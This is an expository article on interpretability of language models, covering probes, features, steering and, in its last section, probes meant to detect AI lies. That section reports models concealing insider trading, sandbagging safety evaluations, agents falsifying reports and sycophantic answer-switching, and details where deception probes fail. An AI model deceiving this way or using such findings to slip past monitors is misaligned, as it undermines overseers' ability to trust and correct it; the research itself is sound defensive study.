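# Interpretability of large language models: probes, circuits, sparse features and their limits

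## What the tools read inside a language model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained machine learning model has learned and why it produces its outputs. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, that a training procedure adjusts until the model predicts text well. Engineers write the procedure but do not choose the parameters, which come without labels, so a developer can inspect every number in a model and still be unable to explain one of its answers. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that examines these internal numbers and tests explanations by changing them.

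*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to start interpreting a network. A researcher can take the network apart, guess what each part does and test the guess, or begin with a concept, such as truthfulness, and search the network for something that matches it. Both require some knowledge of what happens between the prompt and the answer.

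### From prompt to prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D" as an illustration. The model receives the prompt as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with "Dursley" split into "D", "urs" and "ley". It then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The sensible continuation here is "urs".

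For each token the model looks up a vector, meaning a list of numbers, in a table known as the embedding. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, put the length of this list at hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. From then on the model keeps one running vector per token, the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds its own results back. If h₀ is the embedding, a₁ the output of the first layer's attention heads and m₁ the output of its feed-forward block (MLP), then the vector after one layer is

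h₁ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁

and after the 96 layers of GPT-3 it is

h₉₆ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + … + (a₉₆ + m₉₆).

Leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalization, the final vector is a plain sum, so researchers can ask how much a single component contributed to it. But each term depends on the ones before it, so removing an early term also changes the later ones.

Attention heads, several of which run in parallel in each layer, move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, takes a weighted sum of information from their positions, and adds the result to the token's vector. In a toy model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, two heads handle a repeated name like Dursley. One copies to each token some information about the previous token, so the vector at the first "urs" includes information about "D". At the final "D", a head in a later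 layer gives that "urs" position a high weight and copies "urs" forward.

The MLP works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function such as ReLU (which turns negative numbers into zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to produce a vector of the same length as the residual stream. Each number between the two matrices is a neuron. Researchers tend to say that heads route information, and that MLPs transform it and retrieve facts, which is a fair first approximation.

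After the last layer, the model uses only the vector at the final "D" to predict the next token. It compares this vector with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a score called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

### Activations, directions and features

An activation is the vector that a model computes at one layer for one token. Individual entries of the residual stream mean little by themselves, because one could rotate the whole stream and adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, which would change the entries but not the model's behavior. It makes more sense to ask what a single neuron responds to, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers therefore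 look for properties along directions, which may involve all the entries of an activation.

A direction is a fixed vector. The dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results, measures how far an activation points along that direction. Suppose activations had only three numbers, and the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) tracked whether a text is in French. The activation (3, 5, 1) would score 0.6×3 + 0×5 + 0.8×1 = 2.6, while (3, 5, −2) would score 1.8 + 0 − 1.6 = 0.2. The two activations differ only in their third entry, so someone who looked only at the first two would miss the difference.

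In this example, "French" is a feature, meaning a property of the input or of the model's state that the model represents internally. For the token "dog", Rai and colleagues suggest features such as "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". But the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "feature" only for structures that also affect what the model does.

That features correspond to directions is an assumption, the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave it wide currency. Their stock example comes from word vectors, where taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" lands near "queen". The phrase covers more than one claim, however. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separated three:

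- the differences within pairs such as king/queen and man/woman all point the same way;
- a linear classifier can read the property off the activation;
- adding a vector changes the property and leaves other properties alone.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" proves that different notions of linear representation can be unified under a suitable definition of angle. A definition has to be chosen because training does not settle which angles are meaningful. One can stretch the space of vectors and compensate elsewhere without changing any output probability. According to the same paper, a classifier may also pick up more than its target. If French texts were disproportionately about men, a classifier trained to detect French could also partly detect whether a text is about men.

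Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the proof covers only the last layer. They also separate a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples. Some models represent the days of the week in a circle, which a single direction could not do because it would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends. The weak version is much harder to refute and therefore less informative. Whether a feature appears linear also depends on how one defines it. In a small model trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy.

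A second hypothesis, superposition, proposes that a network stores more features than it has neurons or dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Neurons certainly have to share the residual stream's dimensions. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions.

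Features with overlapping directions can interfere with each other. If three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, one active at strength 1 reads as 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along each of the other two. A ReLU removes this interference by setting the −0.5 readings to zero. But when two features are active together at strength 1, each reads as 0.5. The arrangement works as long as features are sparse, meaning seldom active. Elhage and colleagues saw this in small networks trained on synthetic data. With five features and two dimensions, the network represented only the two most important features when all were often active, and more when they were rarely active. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

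*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) has since proved that the number of features a model can store can grow exponentially with its number of neurons, even if the model must read them out linearly. The proof does not establish whether trained models use this capacity. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, partly because neurons can become polysemantic without it, and researchers continue to dispute how much it explains.

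### Reading, removing and adding

A researcher can read an activation, remove or replace part of it, or add to it. In the three-number example, reading gives the score of 2.6. Removing a direction is usually called ablation. To remove the French direction from (3, 5, 1), the researcher subtracts 2.6 times that direction, which leaves (1.44, 5, −1.08), with a score of zero. Swapping in an activation from another run is usually called activation patching, and adding a direction is called steering. Adding twice the French direction to (3, 5, −2) gives (4.2, 5, −0.4) and raises the score from 0.2 to 2.2. After any of these changes, the researcher lets the model finish its computation and compares the output with the original.

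Reading supports only the claim that the information is present. Removing or replacing it can support the stronger claim that the model uses it, if the output changes as expected. If the output doesn't change, the model may still use the information, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere. To claim that a part suffices for a behavior, a researcher has to copy that part into another run, or keep it and disable the rest, and find that the behavior occurs. Steering provides somewhat weaker evidence of sufficiency. If adding a direction changes the output, the direction can influence the behavior, but Barez and colleagues warn that the added vector may disturb several features at once or work through a route the model does not normally take.

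A language model can contain information that it doesn't use. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines trials on which a model gave the wrong answer in a task with about fifty candidate answers. Researchers trained a linear probe, a small classifier that does little more than take dot products, on the last-layer residual stream from those trials, which is the last vector before the output. In one setting, the probe recovered the correct answer 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the rate of guessing.

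*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) also found linguistic properties in sentence representations whose main task did not need them. Even when a probe uses some of the same information as the model, it may rely mostly on other information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a true/false probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B into smaller directions using a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary). Removing directions that both the probe and the model relied on flipped the model's output up to 27% of the time, compared with 6% for an equal number of directions that only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones.

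Intervening on a model's activations sometimes supports what a probe found. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) used probes to recover a running count and position almost perfectly from two models. It then patched the corresponding part of the activations in one of them, and that model's next-token predictions changed accordingly.

### What counts as a replication

Any of these claims can hold in one experiment and fail in the next, so it matters what exactly a repetition varies.

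The easiest change is to use new prompts. Lee and colleagues cite GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014 that reportedly solved 75% of analogies like king/queen. Its accuracy fell below 30% on a larger set of analogies.

A random seed is an arbitrary number that determines the random choices in a training run. Retraining a probe or a sparse autoencoder with a new seed shows whether it produces the same result. Barez and colleagues want probing studies to report this, along with the effect of splitting the data differently. Retraining the language model itself with a new seed is a much harder test and takes far more computation.

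Findings about one model may not hold for new ones. Rai and colleagues use the term universality for the extent to which similar features and circuits (subsets of a model's components and connections said to carry out one behavior) appear across models and tasks. The more they recur, the more researchers can apply work on small models to large ones instead of starting again with each model. A finding can also carry over only in part. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), relations between broader and narrower categories were linearly readable in all four models tested, but in one, Qwen3 14B, the same directions had only a weak effect on the words the model predicted. More data does not solve this problem, because developers keep releasing new models. Lee and colleagues contrast this with physics, where the universe stays the same while researchers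 gather evidence.

Finally, other researchers can repeat the work with their own code, because a team that reruns its own pipeline will repeat its mistakes and any choices it forgot to report.

### The field from 1986 to 2026

Researchers studied the insides of neural networks long before the term "mechanistic interpretability" was in use. A history of the field by Barez and colleagues goes back to Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work on concepts spread over many units and Jeffrey Elman's 1991 study of the hidden states of a small network as it read sentences word by word. Probing classifiers became popular in language research in the second half of the 2010s. The transformer was introduced in 2017, and by 2019 researchers were arguing about whether its attention weights explain its behavior.

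In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues set out a program for finding circuits in image models. Anthropic researchers applied the approach to small transformers in 2021, and studies of circuits in language models followed over the next two years. Researchers began using sparse autoencoders on language models in 2023 and had applied them to models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. Attribution graphs, which trace influences between learned features on a single prompt, appeared in 2025. That year researchers also compared several of the field's tools with simple baselines. Newer methods train a language model to describe activations in words.

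Researchers now disagree about the goal of interpretability. In 2025, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and colleagues argued for working on immediate safety tasks without waiting for a full understanding of models, which was a change of strategy for the lab. The same year, Leo Gao argued for seeking a complete causal account of what models compute, even if that takes a lot of resources. Others study how mechanisms form during training, or try to get models to explain their own internals.

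## How a probing classifier works and what its accuracy shows

A probing classifier, or probe, is the standard tool for reading a property from a language model's activations. The researcher runs labeled texts through the unchanged model, then trains a small second model to predict the labels from the activations alone. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the idea to studies of word vectors from 2015 and stresses that a probe's score depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the language model.

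### Training a probe

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B write out their reasoning on 25 tasks, and saved the activations for the reasoning tokens. They then copied these activations, one at a time, into a run of the same question in which the model had to answer immediately. The probe had to predict which copied activations led to the correct answer.

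That gives a dataset of activations, each labeled 1 or 0. In other studies the labels come from human annotators, who might mark each word's part of speech or whether a statement is a lie. The definition of the label matters. The Othello probes worked far better with the labels "mine or theirs" than with "black or white".

The researcher also has to pick a layer. According to *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026), people either use a middle layer, on the theory that middle layers contain the most information, or train a probe on every layer and keep the best. Training on every layer takes much more compute but fits the choice of layer to the property being probed. It also requires separate data for choosing the layer, because in a model with 32 layers, the best of the 32 test scores will be partly due to luck.

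The usual probe is a logistic regression. For an activation h, it computes

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here w is a direction with as many entries as h, b is a single number, and p is the estimated probability that the label is 1. A score w·h + b of 0 gives p = 0.5, and a score of 2 gives p = 0.88. Training adjusts w and b to minimize the average of −log(probability of the correct label), usually with a penalty on large weights. With more than two labels, the probe has one direction per label and a softmax in place of σ.

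Finally, the researcher tests the probe on held-out data. Activations from one chain of reasoning resemble each other, so Mehrafarin and Konstas split their data by question and never tested a probe on a chain it had trained on. Only 17% of Llama's activations led to the right answer, so a probe that always predicted "no" would be 83% accurate. They therefore reported AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. It averaged 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

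A simpler method finds a direction without training by taking the difference of class means, w = (average activation with label 1) − (average activation with label 0). It often classifies about as well as a trained probe but gives a different direction. Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers, (2 + n, n) when the property is present and (n, n) when it is absent, where n is noise that averages zero. The difference of means is (2, 0), so its scores vary with the noise. A trained probe can find (1, −1), which cancels the noise and separates the classes perfectly, although the second number is unrelated to the property.

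Different directions can give nearly the same accuracy in real models too. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) sorted a model's failures on medical questions into three classes. Trained probes reached 51.2% accuracy and mean differences reached 51.5%, but the two methods found different directions. A researcher therefore can't use accuracy to decide which direction to remove or add in an experiment on the model.

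### Combining tokens, and how complex to make the probe

A simple probe takes one vector, so the researcher has to reduce the activations of a text's many tokens to one. The researcher can use the last token's activation, since attention heads may have copied information there from all the earlier tokens. Mean pooling averages the activations over all tokens, and max pooling takes the highest value of each entry across tokens. The best method varies by task. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found that the last token did best on environmental content, while max pooling did best on social and governance content.

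An attention probe learns how to combine the tokens. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one in which a trained vector scores each token, a softmax turns the scores into weights, and a linear classifier takes the weighted average as input.

Averaging a probe's scores over a long text can hide a high score on a single token. If one token scores 10 and 999 others score 0, the mean is 0.01. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that attention probes raised too many false alarms on long texts. One of its alternatives keeps only the highest-scoring token for each of the probe's attention heads. Another averages the scores within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average.

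Researchers also disagree about how complex a probe should be. A linear probe can't detect a property that holds when exactly one of two entries is positive, while a small MLP can. Belinkov cites an argument for using the most complex probe available, because it gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain. But activations usually preserve most of the input text, so a powerful enough probe with enough data could learn almost any task from them, just as it could from the text itself. Its success would then show little about the language model.

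### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their real task was to label each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task they gave every distinct word a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the real tags. If "dog" drew the tag for adverbs, then every "dog" in the data counted as an adverb. There is no grammar to find here, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They defined

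selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Their results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from before transformers took over, were as follows.

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

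The large MLP gained a tenth of a point on the real task and could memorize almost everything. Shrinking it or giving it less training data helped, but dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably help. The probes also made different mistakes. The MLP tended to tag "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, perhaps because it combined the final "s" with signs of a proper noun.

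A control can also expose a problem other than memorization. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied function vectors, which are directions that make a model perform a task when one adds them to its activations. One task was to name the color of an object. Nadaf trained an MLP probe to predict the color from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, and counted a prediction as correct if the right color was among the probe's ten highest-scoring tokens. The probe scored 0.824, which looks impressive. But an identical probe trained on shuffled labels scored 0.882, so

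selectivity = 0.824 − 0.882 = −0.058.

The control probe scores high because the task has only about eight colors, so a probe that ignores the object and lists common colors scores about 0.88. Memorization can't explain the score, because Nadaf tested both probes only on objects absent from their training data. The same thing happened in all six models Nadaf tested, and without the control each result would have counted as a success. When the task was to name an object's category, the probe on Gemma-2-9B scored 0.934 and its control only 0.199.

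However, the negative selectivity does not show that the color is missing from the activations. With ten guesses and about eight possible answers, even an excellent probe could hardly score better than a poor one. Counting only the top guess would have been a better test.

### Why selectivity is not enough

Control tasks rest on the assumption that activations don't help with random labels, so that the control score measures the probe alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting* by resetting all of GPT-2's weights to random values. An MLP probe's control accuracy fell from 69.6% to 45.7%, and a logistic regression's from 48.8% to 35.8%. The trained model's activations evidently did help with random labels, presumably because training makes it easier to tell words apart.

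This makes selectivity hard to compare across models or layers. A probe on ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate than one on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe with both the original task and the control task. Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of words, but that it is less clear how to build them for properties of whole sentences.

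A second baseline is to train the same probe on a randomized copy of the model. On part-of-speech tags, Li and colleagues' logistic regression scored 89.6% with the trained GPT-2 and 38.8% with the random one. The baseline is harder to beat when less of the model is randomized. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and put an untrained network on top, and a linear probe still reached 96.3%. A probe on ELMo's trained second layer was barely more accurate, but its selectivity was 31.4 points, compared with 20.6 for the untrained network.

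In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure how difficult it is for a probe to reach its accuracy. In their setup, a sender has both the activations and the labels, and a receiver has only the activations. If they share a probe that assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. That is 1 bit when p = 0.5, and about 5.5 bits when the probe assigns equal probability to 45 tags.

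In the version that is easiest to run, the sender transmits a first small block of t₁ labels without a probe. Both sides train a probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With K possible labels, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | activations),

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. If the activations have a clear pattern, the probe learns it from few examples and the remaining labels are cheap to send. Random tags stay expensive for much longer.

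On ELMo's word vectors, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on the control task (96.3%) than on real part-of-speech tags (93.7%), but the description length was greater for the control task (302 kilobits against 173). Across ten probe settings, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight, whereas description length ranked them correctly in all ten. The difference between a trained ELMo and a randomized one was also clearer in description length (192 against 294 kilobits) than in accuracy (97.8% against 95.7%). Description length is a better measure of how easily a property can be extracted, but it can't establish whether the model uses that property.

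### Erasing what the probe found

To test whether a model uses a property, one can erase the property and see whether the model gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) with BERT, a transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides. Removing one direction is rarely enough because other directions may track the same property, so the researchers trained a linear probe, removed the directions it used, and repeated both steps on what remained until a probe could do no better than always choosing the most common label.

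The procedure has two controls. One removes the same number of random directions, because any damage to an activation might hurt the model's performance. The other gives the true labels back to the later part of the model and retrains that part. If performance recovers, the loss of the property can account for the drop in performance.

Erasing coarse part-of-speech tags cut BERT's word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%. Restoring the tags raised accuracy to 97.3%. A probe could tell whether a word starts a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer, yet erasing that information left word prediction almost unchanged at 94.2%. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much erasure reduced word prediction accuracy, although six is a small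 sample.

In these tests, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's main training task, erasing phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and random removal lowered it by 0.3. The model may therefore make some use of phrase boundaries after all.

The test also works less well for properties that occupy many directions. To erase grammatical relations, Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Accuracy fell to 7.1%, but removing dimensions at random also lowered it to 12.3%. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, so a later layer might still recover the property nonlinearly. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reran the experiments and got somewhat different numbers but the same overall conclusions. It recommends two newer erasure methods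 that remove the target more precisely.

Inspecting a probe's weights is no substitute for intervening on the model. *Decodability is Not Causality* analyzed a true/false probe and found only about 12% overlap between the directions the probe gave weight to and those that most affected the model's answer.

### Directions that steer but cannot be decoded

Conversely, adding a direction can produce the right answer even when nobody can find that answer in the model's activations beforehand. Nadaf built each function vector by averaging the last-token activations for prompts with 15 worked examples and subtracting the average for prompts without examples. To look for the answer in unsteered runs, Nadaf used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to the activations of earlier layers and needs no training.

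The 12 tasks and six models gave 72 combinations. In ten of them, steering worked more than 10% of the time, but at every layer the correct answer was among the lens's top ten tokens for less than 10% of prompts. The most striking case was naming capitals with Llama-3.1-8B, where steering reached 88% accuracy and the lens 5.6%. Three combinations showed the opposite pattern.

Nadaf interprets a function vector as an instruction, such as "name the capital", which later layers carry out. The vectors did work best in early layers, and applying the model's final step to them gave mostly unrelated tokens. On this view, the answer is unreadable because the model has not yet computed it.

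An MLP probe with a control did find the answer in five of the ten cases, including the capitals. The other five are weaker evidence than they look:

- Three of them are the object-color task, for which the top-ten measure was nearly useless.
- The probe sometimes failed where the answer was plainly there. On past tenses in Llama it scored 5.6% and the logit lens 67.8%, probably because the test words had answers that the probe had never seen in training.
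- The scoring differed too. Steering got credit if the answer appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens, but the lens had to find it as the very next token.

So the gap between steering and decoding seems real, but its size is uncertain.

### Decodability during training

To find out when information becomes decodable, some researchers probe versions of a model saved during training. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, used 19 saved versions of two Pythia models and measured decodability as selectivity. In the smaller model, the decodability of whether the next verb should be singular or plural rose fastest around training step 297, while the model's accuracy on a test of grammatical agreement rose fastest around step 1,414. The gap may be smaller than it appears, because a classifier given only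 the last word before the verb already scored 84.7%, and the probe needed roughly 1,000 steps to reach 93%.

Information can also stay decodable after a model starts relying on it less. Early in training, the models' predictions came close to simple word frequencies (at step 256 in the smaller model and step 128 in the larger one), then moved away from them. A probe could still decode word frequency from the activations long afterwards.

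Steering tends to start working late in training. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) found that researchers could prompt a model to express anger before they could induce it by adding a direction to the model's activations. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) also found that the benefit of probe-guided steering grew from almost nothing during Pythia's training, while probe accuracy rose too.

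A probe can recover the right answer on trials that the model got wrong, as in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*. Ravulapalli and Chadha also question the common inference that the model in such cases had the information but discarded it before the output. If the correct answer always came second in the model's own ranking, a probe could be right on every error even though the output scores contained the same information. When they compared decoders on errors from late in training, they detected no advantage for one that read the final activation over one that saw only the model's scores for the candidate answers.

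## Probes for truth and deception

A probe that could detect when a language model asserts something it believes to be false would work as a lie detector. It would need little extra compute, because the model already computes the activations. Labeling examples for the probe is difficult, because a false statement is a lie rather than a mistake only if the speaker believes it is false, and nobody can look up what a model believes.

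### Searching for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid using labels, because human labels fail when people are mistaken or cannot check the answer. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

CCS completes each of a list of yes/no questions twice. "Are cats mammals?" gives the text x⁺, which ends in "Yes", and the text x⁻, which ends in "No". The two texts differ in their last word and in which one is true. To remove the first difference, the researchers subtracted the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and did the same for "No". They then trained a linear probe p, with outputs between 0 and 1, to minimize the average over all questions of

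L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, so the second term penalizes it unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The probe's answer is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which is 0.85 in the first example and means "yes". The loss does not determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored both readings and kept the more accurate one.

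On average across five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for a bias toward one option, and 83.7% for a logistic regression trained with labels. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe appeared to have found information in the model that the model's answers did not reflect.

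Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any other yes/no property of the questions satisfies the loss just as well. Let h be 1 if a question mentions an animal and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h has the loss

L = [h − h]² + min{h, 1 − h}² = 0,

which is the lowest possible. The loss therefore gives no reason to expect truth rather than animals.

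The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They took film reviews that CCS could sort into positive and negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the CCS runs sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and the probes learned Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The activations still contained that sentiment, but it was no longer the most prominent difference between prompts. The single direction along which the paired activations varied most gave predictions much like those of CCS, so the logical constraint probably contributed little.

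### Directions for true and false statements

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) returned to labeled data but chose statements with little ambiguity, such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada" or "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They trained probes on one topic and tested them on others. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, probes trained only on number comparisons classified Spanish–English translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy.

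A truth probe might just be detecting probable text, since true sentences tend to be more probable. Negated statements help test this because their most likely completions can be false. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model considers "France" the most likely country. Probes trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets of such statements, so the truth probes must have used something else. But the truth probes also had trouble with negation. In some layers, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was roughly perpendicular to the one for their negated versions. Training on both versions helped the probes generalize.

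Marks and Tegmark also added their directions to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model moved toward labeling them "TRUE". A score of 1 means the model labeled them "TRUE" as confidently as it did true statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference of class means for cities scored 0.77 and the logistic regression direction only 0.13, though the two were about equally accurate as classifiers. This is good evidence that the mean difference affects the model's verdict, but weaker evidence that it represents truth, because the mean difference between likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 on the same test. Marks and Tegmark also say that their simple statements cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed".

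### From false statements to lies

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, trained probes to detect deception. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Apollo team trained one of them. Each training pair contains the same true scientific fact twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. A logistic regression learns to distinguish the two cases using the activations on the fact's tokens, excluding the last five. The team trained a second probe on short role-play scenarios in which a character has a motive either to tell the truth or to deceive someone.

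The tests on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct used quite different situations. In one, the model conceals insider trading, and in another it sandbags, meaning it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) points out that the insider-trading lies were spontaneous, whereas in training the model had been under instructions. Jayabahu's *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that the probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, logistic regression did best at telling deceptive responses from unrelated conversations, but had little advantage over other probes at telling deceptive responses from honest ones.

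Even an AUROC this high can go with a poor detector. Someone who monitors a million honest responses with a 1% false-alarm rate has ten thousand false alarms to deal with, so what matters is how many lies the probe catches at a strict threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsified reports by AI agents. Its AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the falsifications at a 2% false-alarm rate and 18.9% at 1%. (The agents ran on Gemini, and the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts.)

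### Tests on other kinds of lie

In 2026 several groups tested whether such probes work on lies unlike those in their training data. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They added two kinds of lie. For sycophantic lies, they asked the model a science question, asked it again after a user with impressive credentials had stated a different answer, and kept the cases where the model switched. For expectation-inverted lies, they told the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement broke the user's expectation and counted as the lie.

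Probes had an AUROC above 0.95 when tested on the domain they were trained on. Probes trained on one of the five kinds of truth also worked on the other four, but their AUROC fell to about 0.55 on the two kinds of lie. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary truths. This is at least partly due to the labels, because if true statements are labeled as lies in training, a probe that learns to recognize literal truth will also classify ordinary truths as lies.

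A probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one, so a direction that covers them all does exist. Training on one domain simply does not find it. Ying and colleagues could explain nearly all the variation in transfer between two domains (R² = 0.98) by the similarity of their probes' directions w₁ and w₂, measured as

(w₁ᵀ Σ w₂) / √(w₁ᵀ Σ w₁ · w₂ᵀ Σ w₂),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. The matrix gives little weight to directions along which activations hardly vary. Without it, the ordinary cosine between the probes explained only 56%. The formula needs a trained probe for both domains, however, so it can explain a failure but can't warn of one on a kind of lie that nobody has labeled.

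Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes on role-play. They had three models answer factual questions as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or one of 13 other characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, and collected correct answers from the same models in their usual role. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently says as the default assistant when it has no incentive to lie. A user would still receive a false answer, even if one objects that an actor playing a flat-earther isn't lying.

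Most of the probes did well in the first test, but every false answer in it came with a character prompt and every correct one with the standard prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore put both answers after the same character prompt. They also built three datasets in which a property that usually accompanies true answers accompanies false ones instead. In the first, worked examples make the wrong answer more likely than the right one. In the second, the character privately believes the wrong answer. In the third, only the wrong answer follows the instructions. For example, when asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model gives either "(13)" or "[11]". The AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B were as follows.

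| What the probe was trained to tell apart | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood reversed | Belief reversed | Compliance reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Honest and deceptive role-play (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| True and false statements in a chat (adapted from Marks and Tegmark) | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
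| Replies to "Did you lie?" after honest and false answers | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
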